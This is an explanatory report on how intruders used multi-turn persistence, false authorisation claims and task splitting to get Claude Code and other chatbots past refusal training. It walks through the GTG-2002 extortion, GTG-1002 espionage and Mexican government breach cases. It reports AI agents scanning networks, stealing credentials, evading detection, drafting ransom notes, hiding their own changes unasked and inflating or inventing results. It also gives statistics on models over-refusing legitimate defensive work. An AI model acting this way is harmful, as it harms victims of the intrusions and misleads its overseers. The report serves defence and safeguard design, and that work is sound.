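# How multi-turn prompting gets commercial chatbots to assist computer intrusions, and why refusal training does not stop it

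## What chatbots are trained to refuse, and why security work is hard to judge

Commercial chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text they receive. People use them to answer questions, draft documents and write code. The coding skills used to build and defend computer systems can also be used to attack them, so developers train their models to refuse requests that would help with a break-in. Since 2025, several intruders have still obtained such help by persisting through long conversations, lying about who they were and splitting the work into parts that looked harmless.

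### How a model learns to refuse

After its first stage of training, a language model has not yet learned to decline requests. Given the opening of a burglar's manual, it tends to continue the manual. Refusal training then teaches it to decline requests judged harmful. To begin this training, people write down what help the model may give. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, lists creating cyber weapons, along with biological and nuclear ones, among the harms its models should never facilitate.

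*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training that teach OpenAI's models to follow the written policy. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good replies. To make these pairs, OpenAI attaches the relevant policy to a request, has a model reason through the policy and answer, and uses another model to discard answers that break the rules. OpenAI leaves the policy text out of the finished training example, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

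For years, training graded models on whether they correctly complied or correctly refused. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with OpenAI's o3, which was trained that way. It fully answered a technical question about pyrotechnics, then flatly refused a request for the same information in more suspicious words. o3 had learned to judge the asker's intent, but it could do so only from the wording.

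With GPT-5 the company changed how it scores answers in training. The scoring model now rates each answer for safety, *s*, and helpfulness, *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. An answer that gives dangerous detail gets no reward, however useful it is, while a refusal that points to a legitimate alternative can still get a high one. The company also changed the test of safety from what the user seemed to want to whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. If the user states a harmful aim outright, the model should decline even general information. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using prompts from a set of about 9,000 taken from ChatGPT traffic. The newer method produced safer replies to ambiguous requests and did about as well as the older one on openly malicious requests.

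Either way, training gives the model a learned tendency rather than a list of forbidden acts to look up. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use.

### Advising and acting

In an ordinary chat, the model produces text, and a person has to read it, judge whether it is any good and carry it out. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, runs commands and edits files itself. The user sets a goal, and the agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes for many steps with nobody watching. Refusing is harder in this setting because the agent has to recognise when a series of commands, each routine in programming, adds up to something its developer forbids, whereas a chatbot has to recognise a harmful question. The agent's mistakes also take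 effect immediately on a real machine.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic picked these accounts because it knew enough about them to classify what they did, so the figure may not hold for all abuse. People who used only the chat window scored about as high on the company's risk scale as people who used the agent. The high scores went to those who used the model for work inside a network they had already entered.

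That distinction needs a rough map of an intrusion. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK, which sorts it into 15 goals. Six stages, simplified from that catalogue, are enough to follow the cases:

- Finding weaknesses: the intruder gathers information about the target and looks for flaws in its systems.
- Getting in: the intruder gains a first foothold in the network.
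- Using stolen credentials: the intruder signs in with the names and passwords of real users and passes for one of them.
- Moving between machines: the intruder goes from the first computer to others that hold something of more value.
- Taking data: the intruder copies information out of the network.
- Hiding traces: the intruder makes the activity look normal, or interferes with the tools that would reveal it.

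Older reports call the last stage "defense evasion". In April 2026, MITRE split it into two goals, one for hiding and one for damaging the defenders' tools (*Updates*, 2026). Under the older label, 84.4% of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues examined had used Claude for defense evasion. Only 54 had used Claude to move between machines. Most of the account holders wanted help preparing an attack, above all with writing malicious software, and a small group wanted help carrying one out.

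### The same request from three people

Someone who asks a model to check a particular server for weaknesses might be its administrator doing a monthly check, a specialist the owner has hired for a penetration test (an authorized attack meant to find flaws before intruders do), or a thief looking for a way in. All three can send identical messages, and a technically good answer would be the same for each.

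Security people call this property dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves defence and attack equally. A defender who wants to know whether a flaw matters, for example, has to work out what an attacker could do with it. Dual use is common across the field. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for users of Codex, describes cyber capabilities as "inherently dual-use" and gives penetration testing, vulnerability research and the analysis of malicious software as examples.

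The three senders differ in whether they have the owner's permission, which determines whether the work is lawful. The administrator has it through the job, and the tester has it through a contract, but only for the systems the contract names. The thief does not have it. A model cannot see any of this in the request. It can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, as OpenAI puts it, and it rarely knows the user's full situation or intent. The user can claim to have permission, but the thief can do so as easily as the tester.

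Models that have to judge a request from its text alone sometimes refuse legitimate defensive work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made during an American competition in which they defended live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weaknesses before anyone uses them. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attackers' vocabulary, compared with 11.2% of the rest.

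The models appear to have learned a broad category of text that resembles harmful requests, and some ordinary defensive work falls into it. Crude word-matching does not seem to explain the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained simple predictors to guess which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827, while one that used only the alarming words and the claims of permission scored 0.572.

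Models refused more often when a request stated that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests with such a statement and 11.6% of those without, and when the researchers removed the statement from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suspect that models have learned to associate claims of authority with attempts at deception, though they did not test this. The averages imply that only about 6% of the requests carried such a claim, and the models date from 2024, so the exact figures should not be applied to current systems. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

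Newer models also err by helping too much. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of requests, each putting one underlying task in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious form. The requests covered seven kinds of harm, including computer break-ins. Each reply received a usefulness score from 0 to 1, and unsafe replies received 0. The models averaged 0.42 overall, and the best, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.56. A perfect score is out of reach because a malicious request leaves little room for a reply that is both useful and safe, but most of the avoidable loss came from models giving too much away in response to ambiguous requests. Keeping the answer general did not reliably prevent this, because a general answer could still point to the weak spot. Replies that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often. These results call for some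 caution because Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies and was also among the models tested.

### What the developers permit

The developers' own rules for customers make permission the test. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in a system without its owner's authorisation, gaining unauthorised access, bypassing security controls and creating malicious software. It exempts security research, testing and tool development that comply with the law and meet at least one of three conditions: the user owns or operates the system, the owner has authorised the work, or the work falls within a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws within stated limits, or a similar disclosure scheme. Anthropic added a section on computer and network compromise in September 2025, and its *Usage policy update* (2025) cites the arrival of agents such as Claude Code as a reason.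 The current text, which holds users responsible for what their agents do, took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to such documents.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, are briefer and forbid the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". OpenAI addresses permission in a separate rule for customers it has approved for fuller security help. Under that rule, dual-use work is abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or goes beyond the authorisation granted, as a hired tester might.

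Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or access) or malicious software. It has no clause on authorised testing, so a tester would have to rely on Google's general statement that it may make exceptions on grounds such as education or science. All three companies forbid users from bypassing their safeguards, though Anthropic allows it with prior authorisation.

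These policies bind the customer, but the model may refuse much of the work they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an August 2026 test of its models on advanced security requests that OpenAI devised. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and a version reserved for vetted specialists completed 95.0%. Because OpenAI chose advanced requests, the 1.5% doesn't show how the general model handles everyday security questions. Still, a penetration tester with a signed contract could comply fully with the policy and get almost no help from the general model with requests like these. To get more, the tester has to prove who they are outside the chat. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for instance, asks individuals for a government identity document and testing firms for evidence such as a professional accreditation.

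### Persistence, pretext and task splitting

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or safeguards are meant to prevent. Some jailbreaks are odd strings of text that no ordinary user would write. The ones that recur in real intrusions mostly look like ordinary conversation. They work because the model's refusals depend on how a request is worded, and the model has no way to check whether the user has permission or what the work is for.

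Persistence means continuing after a refusal. A turn is one user message and the model's reply, and a multi-turn jailbreak is spread over several turns. A refusal ends the turn but not the conversation, so the user loses little by trying again. Rewording the request may be enough, since Uppaal and colleagues found that small changes of wording could move a model from a safe reply to an unsafe one even when the meaning and ambiguity stayed the same.

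A pretext is a false claim about who the user is or why the work is allowed, which the model can't learn from the rest of the conversation. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models went along with most requests that included a claim of authority, although such claims raised the refusal rate. The students were telling the truth, but nothing in the text would have revealed a lie. A more suspicious model would stop some liars but also turn away more honest defenders.

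Task splitting divides a harmful job into parts that each look harmless. The model may judge every part correctly and still help with the whole, because the harm lies in the combination, which only the user can see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity the company has observed in a "gray zone" of such harmless-looking requests, including ones to translate a text, modify some code or build a website. In a benchmark by Uppaal and colleagues, models kept their replies safe across all three versions of a task more often when asked for a plan than when asked for an explanation or help with a fault. A split job can consist largely of requests for explanations and help with faults.

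Intruders can combine these methods. MITRE's catalogue entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* describes a September 2025 espionage operation against about 30 organisations. According to the entry, the operators broke their attacks into separate tasks and gave Claude Code invented personas. The agent then did most of the work with little human involvement.

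## Two campaigns of 2025 that used Claude Code: data extortion and state espionage

Anthropic disclosed the espionage operation in November 2025. Three months earlier, it had described a criminal who also used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. The company calls the spies GTG-1002 and the criminal GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", its label for people it observes abusing AI. Nearly everything public about the two cases comes from Anthropic, which could see how the intruders used Claude but little of what they did without it. The company thinks both cases probably reflect how attackers use all the leading models, though it could observe only its own.

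### GTG-2002: one criminal and a coding agent

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an operator who, in about a month, "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Anthropic does not say how many of the 17 lost data, but it describes thefts from several, including a defence contractor and a financial institution.

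This operator copied victims' files and threatened to publish them, rather than encrypting them and selling back the key as ransomware gangs traditionally do. In ransom notes, the operator demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, usually giving victims two or three days to pay. Anthropic also mentions occasional higher demands but does not report whether anyone paid.

Claude Code worked on almost every stage of the intrusions. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and technology. During live break-ins, it identified the important machines, extracted credentials and gave advice on reaching further into the network. It altered malicious tools so that security software would miss them, and tried other approaches when the first attempts failed. It organised the stolen records, which included bank details, patient information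 and social security numbers. It then used the victim's financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote a ransom note that cited the regulations the victim might have broken and exact figures from its accounts.

The operator set the aim, gave the agent preferred methods and a way of ranking targets, and moved it from one victim to the next. Within those instructions, the agent made decisions such as how to get into a network and which data to take. Security researchers call this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", in which a programmer describes what a program should do and a model writes the code.

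The operator falsely claimed to be testing network security under contract. The operator put this claim, along with detailed notes on how to attack, in a file of instructions that Claude Code reads in every session. The claim could explain many of the operator's requests, since hired testers do scan networks and break into them, but it could not explain the ransom notes. The agent continued even when it was calculating how much a victim could afford to pay, by which point the criminal purpose was clear.

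Anthropic does not explain why. The session records in its report are simulations with the details removed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model ever objected or how the operator responded if it did. The model could not see the user's real situation, but that explains only part of this case, because refusal training also failed on requests that were obviously harmful even without that context.

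Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details of the operation with partners. It also began building a classifier for this kind of activity, meaning a separate model that scores prompts or replies and can block them.

### GTG-1002: espionage against about 30 organisations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that needed much less human direction than GTG-2002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and says that people had stayed "very much in the loop" in the earlier campaign.

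The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the two numbers. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, for example, opens by saying that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10 to 17%, which would mean three to five victims. Guru and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country.

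The operators built a framework, a program that sent tasks to Claude Code, collected the results and moved the attack from one stage to the next. This meant they did not type each instruction themselves. The framework connected Claude Code to other tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets models use external software. Most of these tools were open-source security programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, that legitimate testers also use. An operator entered a target, and the framework assigned it to Claude, which often worked on several targets at once.

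Anthropic describes the following division of labour:

| Stage | What Claude Code did | What the operators decided |
|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | Mapped each target's systems and looked for flaws | Which organisations to target, and whether to move on to an active attack |
| Getting in | Prepared and tested a way in, then used it after approval | Whether to approve the break-in |
| Using stolen credentials and moving between machines | Collected credentials and worked out which systems each one opened | Whether to use the credentials, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
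| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and what to keep |

Anthropic estimates in its summary post of the same title (2025) that a person had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack. These interventions could be short. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack and exploring the network behind it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours, and the operator reviewed the results for five to twenty minutes.

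Claude also documented each attack as it went, so the operators could resume after an interruption or hand the work to colleagues. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access to other teams once it had collected the intelligence it wanted.

Anthropic estimates from the volume, speed and pattern of the activity that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the intrusions and that people did the rest. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have sent by hand. Anthropic's summary post originally put the rate at thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day. Claude took in far more data than it produced as text, which Anthropic takes as evidence that it was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for people.

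The percentage covers only running the attacks, not building the framework. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the framework was the hardest part of the whole system and that people had to build it. The percentage also isn't simply a share of the hours worked, because the operator's time in the two examples above is only about 5% of the total, taking the midpoint of each range.

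A high rate of requests shows that a program was sending them, but not how much the model decided for itself, since an ordinary script could send them just as fast. Claude's actions between approvals, such as working out which stolen credentials opened which systems, are better evidence of that, but outsiders have only Anthropic's description of them.

Klein's summary was more modest than the headline figure. He thought the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people, and said the company had not called the operation fully automatic because it still needed a human operator.

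### How the operators got past refusal

The operators got around Claude's refusal training by lying about the purpose of the work and by dividing it up.

According to the full report, they posed as staff of legitimate security firms and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. The summary post says instead that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. Either lie implied that the systems' owner had given permission, which Claude could not check.

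Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified to Congress about the case in December 2025. In his written statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he wrote that the operators used this deception "in some instances", so they may not have needed a story for other tasks.

At the same hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule would also flag honest administrators and testers. Graham called the problem one of the key issues in cybersecurity.

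Many requests needed little explanation because the work was divided. The framework broke each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning a system, checking whether a credential worked or extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each instance is a running copy of the model with its own conversation and no access to the others. If its task is to check a credential, its conversation does not show that another instance took the credential from a victim's server an hour earlier, or what a third will do with the result. The framework kept track of the attack outside the model, combined results from many sessions and used them to write the next requests.

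The operators also spread the work across many accounts, so that each account showed only part of the operation, and routed their traffic through a network that hid its origin. This made the attack harder for both the model and Anthropic's investigators to detect.

Anthropic concludes that Claude carried out the parts "without access to the broader malicious context", but judging by other passages in its report, some instances must have seen a good deal of that context. The report describes Claude as the orchestrator that split up the attacks, assigned the parts and kept track of operations over several days. Claude also documented each attack from beginning to end. In the database example, the agent signs in with stolen credentials, creates a hidden account for later use and sorts the contents by intelligence value, all in a single run.

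The two descriptions are compatible if the instances that saw much of the operation had been told it was an authorised test, while those that saw only a small part saw nothing that needed a cover story. But a tester has no obvious reason to sort a client's data by its value to an intelligence service, so here too the model seems to have missed signs that were available to it. Anthropic has not published the prompts behind these examples, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the false cover story contributed and how much splitting up the work did.

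### Invented results and detection

Most of the attempted break-ins failed, and Claude's errors made extra work for the operators. Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Claude also reported success where it had failed. This is a common error in language models, which can generate a plausible report of a successful break-in whether or not it happened.

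An invented result does more damage in a multi-step attack than in a single answer, because later steps build on it. The operators had to check everything Claude claimed to have achieved, which used up some of the time automation had saved. The need for these checks also helps explain why the framework stopped for human review. Klein said that after listing a target's systems, Claude waited for a person to look at the list before going on to the next stage.

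A program can catch some made-up results, such as a password that doesn't work, but judging whether a document is secret or a discovery is important takes someone who knows the subject. Anthropic gives no error rate, so it's impossible to say how much checking the results slowed the group down.

Evidence from elsewhere suggests that false leads were a real but manageable problem. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, cited Stanford research in which an autonomous testing agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. About 82% of the agent's findings were valid, so an attacker using a similar agent would waste some effort on false leads but still benefit.

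Errors can also reveal that an attacker is using a language model. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes an October 2025 report by the security firm Volexity on a different group with suspected links to China. Volexity concluded that the group was using language models partly because of its "nonsensical decisions".

Anthropic called fabrication an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but defenders should not count on that obstacle to last. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a later theft of corporate sign-in data in which AI agents did nearly all of the work.

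GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect it. Anthropic runs automated checks on how people use Claude, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are used to search for patterns associated with malicious software. One of these checks raised an alert within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, and human investigators took over. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

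Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham pointed to the hidden network, the division of the attack into harmless-looking parts and the deception of the model. The methods that got past refusal had also delayed detection, though they did not prevent it. A monitoring system can pick up a pattern that builds over many requests, while the model can base a refusal only on what it sees in one conversation. The group had already entered some organisations by the time it was detected.

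### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Security researchers began criticising the November report within a day of its publication, many of them for what it left out. Such reports normally include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, domain names or the digital fingerprints of malicious files that other organisations can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none and did not name the security tools the group had used. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained nothing defenders could act on. A specialist who writes as djnn complained about the missing indicators and said little of the report was verifiable. The Stack pointed out that Volexity had published indicators and technical details in its own report a month earlier.

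Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included rival AI developers. Private sharing helps defenders who receive the indicators, but it doesn't help other organisations find out whether the attackers targeted them, or help outside researchers check Anthropic's account.

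Critics also doubted that the campaign was new. Beaumont noted that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that detections for them already existed. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* cites researchers who found that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were not much more effective than hacking tools available for decades.

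Anthropic agrees with part of this. Its report describes a toolkit made up overwhelmingly of standard programs, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. The company claims novelty in who operated the tools. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had built a similar framework earlier in 2025 and used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Their work, like the Stanford research, makes Anthropic's account plausible but cannot confirm what happened in this campaign.

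The autonomy figure drew the sharpest disagreement. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up, which ones ordinary tools could have done as well, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. The approval points and worked examples in the full report partly show how often people intervened. The report does not answer the other questions or include a comparison with a conventional attack on the same targets.

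Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could, and asked why the models gave them what they wanted 90% of the time. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats his remarks. Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90% is the share of the work that Claude did, which Tentler confuses with the share of requests that it accepted. Anthropic's report gives no count of refusals.

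A high acceptance rate would not be very surprising. Models accepted most of the requests from student defenders that Campbell and colleagues studied, and GTG-1002 built its framework to produce requests that looked just as ordinary.

Other critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its model as powerful and its own monitoring as necessary, which is a good reason to want outside evidence. But Meta had released open models, so it had an opposing interest. Anthropic also admits in the report that its safeguards failed and that its product invented results, which a sales pitch would be unlikely to include.

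There was also doubt about who was responsible. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state operations, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work for a Chinese holiday. Graham added that they took lunch breaks.

Working hours are weak evidence for the attribution, because anyone in the region might keep them and a careful impostor could copy them. The infrastructure would be stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the details. China's foreign ministry said the company was making accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*. SC Media reported that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution at the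 time.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested to CyberScoop that they might have wanted Washington to notice. That is speculation, and a simpler possibility is Graham's view that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working as an agent. The operators' identity matters less for understanding how they got past refusal, except that a state can more easily afford to build such a framework and hide its traffic.

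Later publications filled some of the gaps. Graham's testimony explained why the group used many accounts and gave the fullest public account of how Anthropic had detected it. The MITRE ATT&CK entry on the campaign matches the group's actions to standard techniques, as critics had wanted, but it draws mainly on Anthropic's own report and so adds little independent confirmation. The entry describes the group as having a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "high confidence".

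The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues contains the most new technical detail. In one intrusion, Claude got in through a flaw in a public web server, collected keys and other credentials, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems. It adapted to infrastructure the operators had not anticipated and prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. A person then directed the final download. The researchers gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, although the group had used only 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors in the same study. They attribute the difference to the framework, which let the agent link those techniques with little help. This supports both the critics' view that the techniques were ordinary and Anthropic's view that the group combined them in an unusual way. But the score is the company's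 own measure, and the evidence behind it remains private.

Anthropic has since become more open about technical evidence, and its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for newer cases. In that report, the company writes that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and that anyone can now download software that does much of what the group's framework did.

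## The breach of Mexican government agencies, December 2025 to February 2026

About six weeks after Anthropic disclosed the espionage operation, someone began using Claude Code to break into Mexican government agencies. The intruder left the conversations on a poorly secured server, so outsiders could see where Claude objected and how the intruder responded, which Anthropic's two earlier reports had not shown.

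Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the material while searching the internet for signs of current attacks. Its *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026) described the breach in late February, and Bloomberg's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Mexican Data Trove* (2026) drew on a transcript that Gambit supplied. Gambit published a full technical report on 10 April. Most of the figures below come from that report, as summarized in *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026) by SOCRadar, another security company.

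Oasis Security and Trend Micro also examined material from the attacker's infrastructure themselves. Their reports, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) and *Vibe Hacking*, both confirm that Claude refused at first and then helped.

The attacker took about 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million records from the federal tax authority. Gambit told Bloomberg that the attacker wanted a large number of government employees' identities, but did not know what, if anything, the attacker had done with them.

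### From objection to compliance

The attacker wrote in Spanish and began with the tax authority. They used a bug bounty as a pretext and asked Claude to play an expert hacker taking part in it. This was plausible because government agencies do run bug bounties.

Claude warned that the purpose looked malicious. It objected in particular when the attacker's rules for the supposed test included deleting logs and command history. "Specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are ..." it wrote in the transcript that Bloomberg quotes. It added that genuine bug hunters need to document their work to report it. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026), an article for the Thomson Reuters Institute, says Claude also asked for verification.

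Up to this point, the model did about as well as anyone could from the text alone, as it detected that the instructions did not fit the story.

The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a long set of written instructions, which Claude carried into later sessions. Miranda places this change three minutes after the suspicious rules. No published account mentions proof that the attacker had permission, and the target was still the tax authority, so Claude's reasons for objecting still applied when it began to help.

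The 2025 extortionist had also kept a cover story and attack notes in a file that Claude Code read in every session. In both cases the instructions carried over between sessions, but a model's objections do not carry over unless someone records them.

Gambit Security wrote that the attacker got past the refusals in about 40 minutes. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* repeats this as the time it took to jailbreak Claude. SOCRadar instead describes the 40 minutes as the time between the first refusal and the moment the attacker could run commands on a live government server. If SOCRadar and Miranda are both right, the attacker needed only a few minutes to change the model's behaviour and spent most of the 40 minutes on the break-in.

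The accounts also differ on how the attacker overcame the refusals. Gambit credits the switch from conversation to written instructions. Anthropic told Bloomberg that the attacker probed Claude continuously until a jailbreak worked, and Oasis Security says the attacker kept changing the scenario until the model cooperated. Trend Micro likewise found that repeated attempts to present the work as an authorised exercise eventually succeeded.

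These accounts may describe different moments. The logs cover 34 sessions and several victims, and the attacker could have overcome the model's first objections with instructions and later ones with persistence. Either way, the attacker never had to answer the question about permission.

### Hiding traces as a warning sign

Claude's objection to deleting logs is the most useful part of the transcript for anyone designing a safeguard. A tester could make most of the same requests as an intruder, but has reason to keep the owner's logs. Testers are paid to report what happened, and the owner needs the logs to check that report and repair the damage. A model can also detect a request to destroy logs from its text, which does not show whether the user has permission to test the system.

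Some people have legitimate reasons to ask how to hide an intrusion. Some companies hire testers to find out whether their security staff will notice an intrusion, and those testers try to avoid detection, though they normally keep their own records and leave the client's logs alone. Researchers who study malicious software also need to understand how it hides its activity. A request to erase the records of a particular live system is a stronger sign of a real attack than a general question about how intruders hide.

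Defense evasion was common among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, which suggests that the sign would come up often, though defense evasion covers much more than deleting logs. Their data also cannot show how many honest users make similar requests, which a safeguard's designer would need to know to estimate false alarms.

The Mexican logs also show how the sign can disappear from the prompts. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a later session in which Claude gained full control of a civil registry's server and then disguised changes it had made there, although the attacker had not asked it to do so in that session. Check Point thinks this behaviour was consistent with the earlier instructions. Claude had objected when the attacker openly asked it to hide evidence, but later did something similar as a routine part of the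 job.

A safeguard that checks only the user's messages for this sign would have caught the first instance but missed the second. To catch both, it would also have to check the standing instructions and the commands the agent runs.

### Five commands for every prompt

Gambit counted 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that Claude Code ran in response across the 34 sessions, or about 4.9 commands per prompt. An average session had 32 prompts and 156 commands.

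The ratio matters because many safeguards judge what the user types. In this case, prompts made up only about 17% of all prompts and commands. The rest were commands the model chose after reading the results of earlier ones. If a safeguard wrongly lets one prompt through, an average of about five commands follow before it gets another prompt to judge. The number varies, since a question may lead to no commands and a broad instruction may lead to a long series.

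A prompt may also be as vague as a request to continue or fix an error, so that only the commands show that the agent is working inside a tax authority's network. Each command may look routine, so a safeguard would have to check the sequence and the machine on which it runs.

Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands in the campaign, according to SOCRadar. Gambit worked from the attacker's files and counted only commands run on remote machines, so this figure is not comparable with Anthropic's estimate for the espionage campaign, which covered all the hands-on work.

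The prompt count suggests that people were more involved here than in the espionage campaign, where they stepped in only a few times per attack. In the Mexican breach, the attacker sent Claude roughly 20 prompts a day from late December to mid-February. Trend Micro found that the attacker supervised the agent and interrupted it when it went in the wrong direction. Gambit, quoted by Miranda, called the breach "a hybrid, human-directed operation".

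That supervision did not require great expertise. The attacker asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems, and Miranda finds some of the requests strikingly vague for someone deep inside a government network. A refusal would presumably have hindered this attacker more than it would hinder an expert, who could do the refused step by hand.

The 1,088 prompts do not include the attacker's use of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The attacker used a 17,550-line program to collect technical data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and send it to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API, which lets software use a model directly. The model returned 2,597 reports, about 8.5 per server. The attacker then used these reports to set tasks for new Claude sessions, as Check Point Research describes.

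Because of the split, each company could see only part of the operation. Anthropic could see an agent working on government systems but not how the attacker had produced the analysis that guided it. OpenAI could see requests to summarise server data, which a system administrator might also send, but not the intrusion the data came from.

### What Claude went on refusing

Miranda writes that everything went smoothly for the attacker after the change of approach, but the other accounts contradict this. Live Science quotes Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, as writing that Claude "refused or resisted certain requests" throughout the campaign. Claude questioned whether operations were legitimate, asked for evidence of authorisation and declined to make specific tools. Anthropic also told Bloomberg that Claude had occasionally refused requests after the campaign was under way.

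Trend Micro found that the agent became cautious and often declined when a prompt explicitly named the target as a government body. That reaction is sensible, but it depends on what the attacker chooses to write. It is also a crude test of whether the user has permission, since governments hire security testers and intruders also attack targets that are not governments.

None of these accounts includes how many times Claude refused, which tools it declined to make or how much time the attacker lost. The campaign's pace suggests that the delay was small. Trend Micro found that the attacker compromised six government entities between 27 December and 4 January, nine days that include the initial refusals. Gambit recovered more than 400 custom attack scripts and 20 programs tailored to particular flaws, so Claude's refusals did not leave the attacker short of tools.

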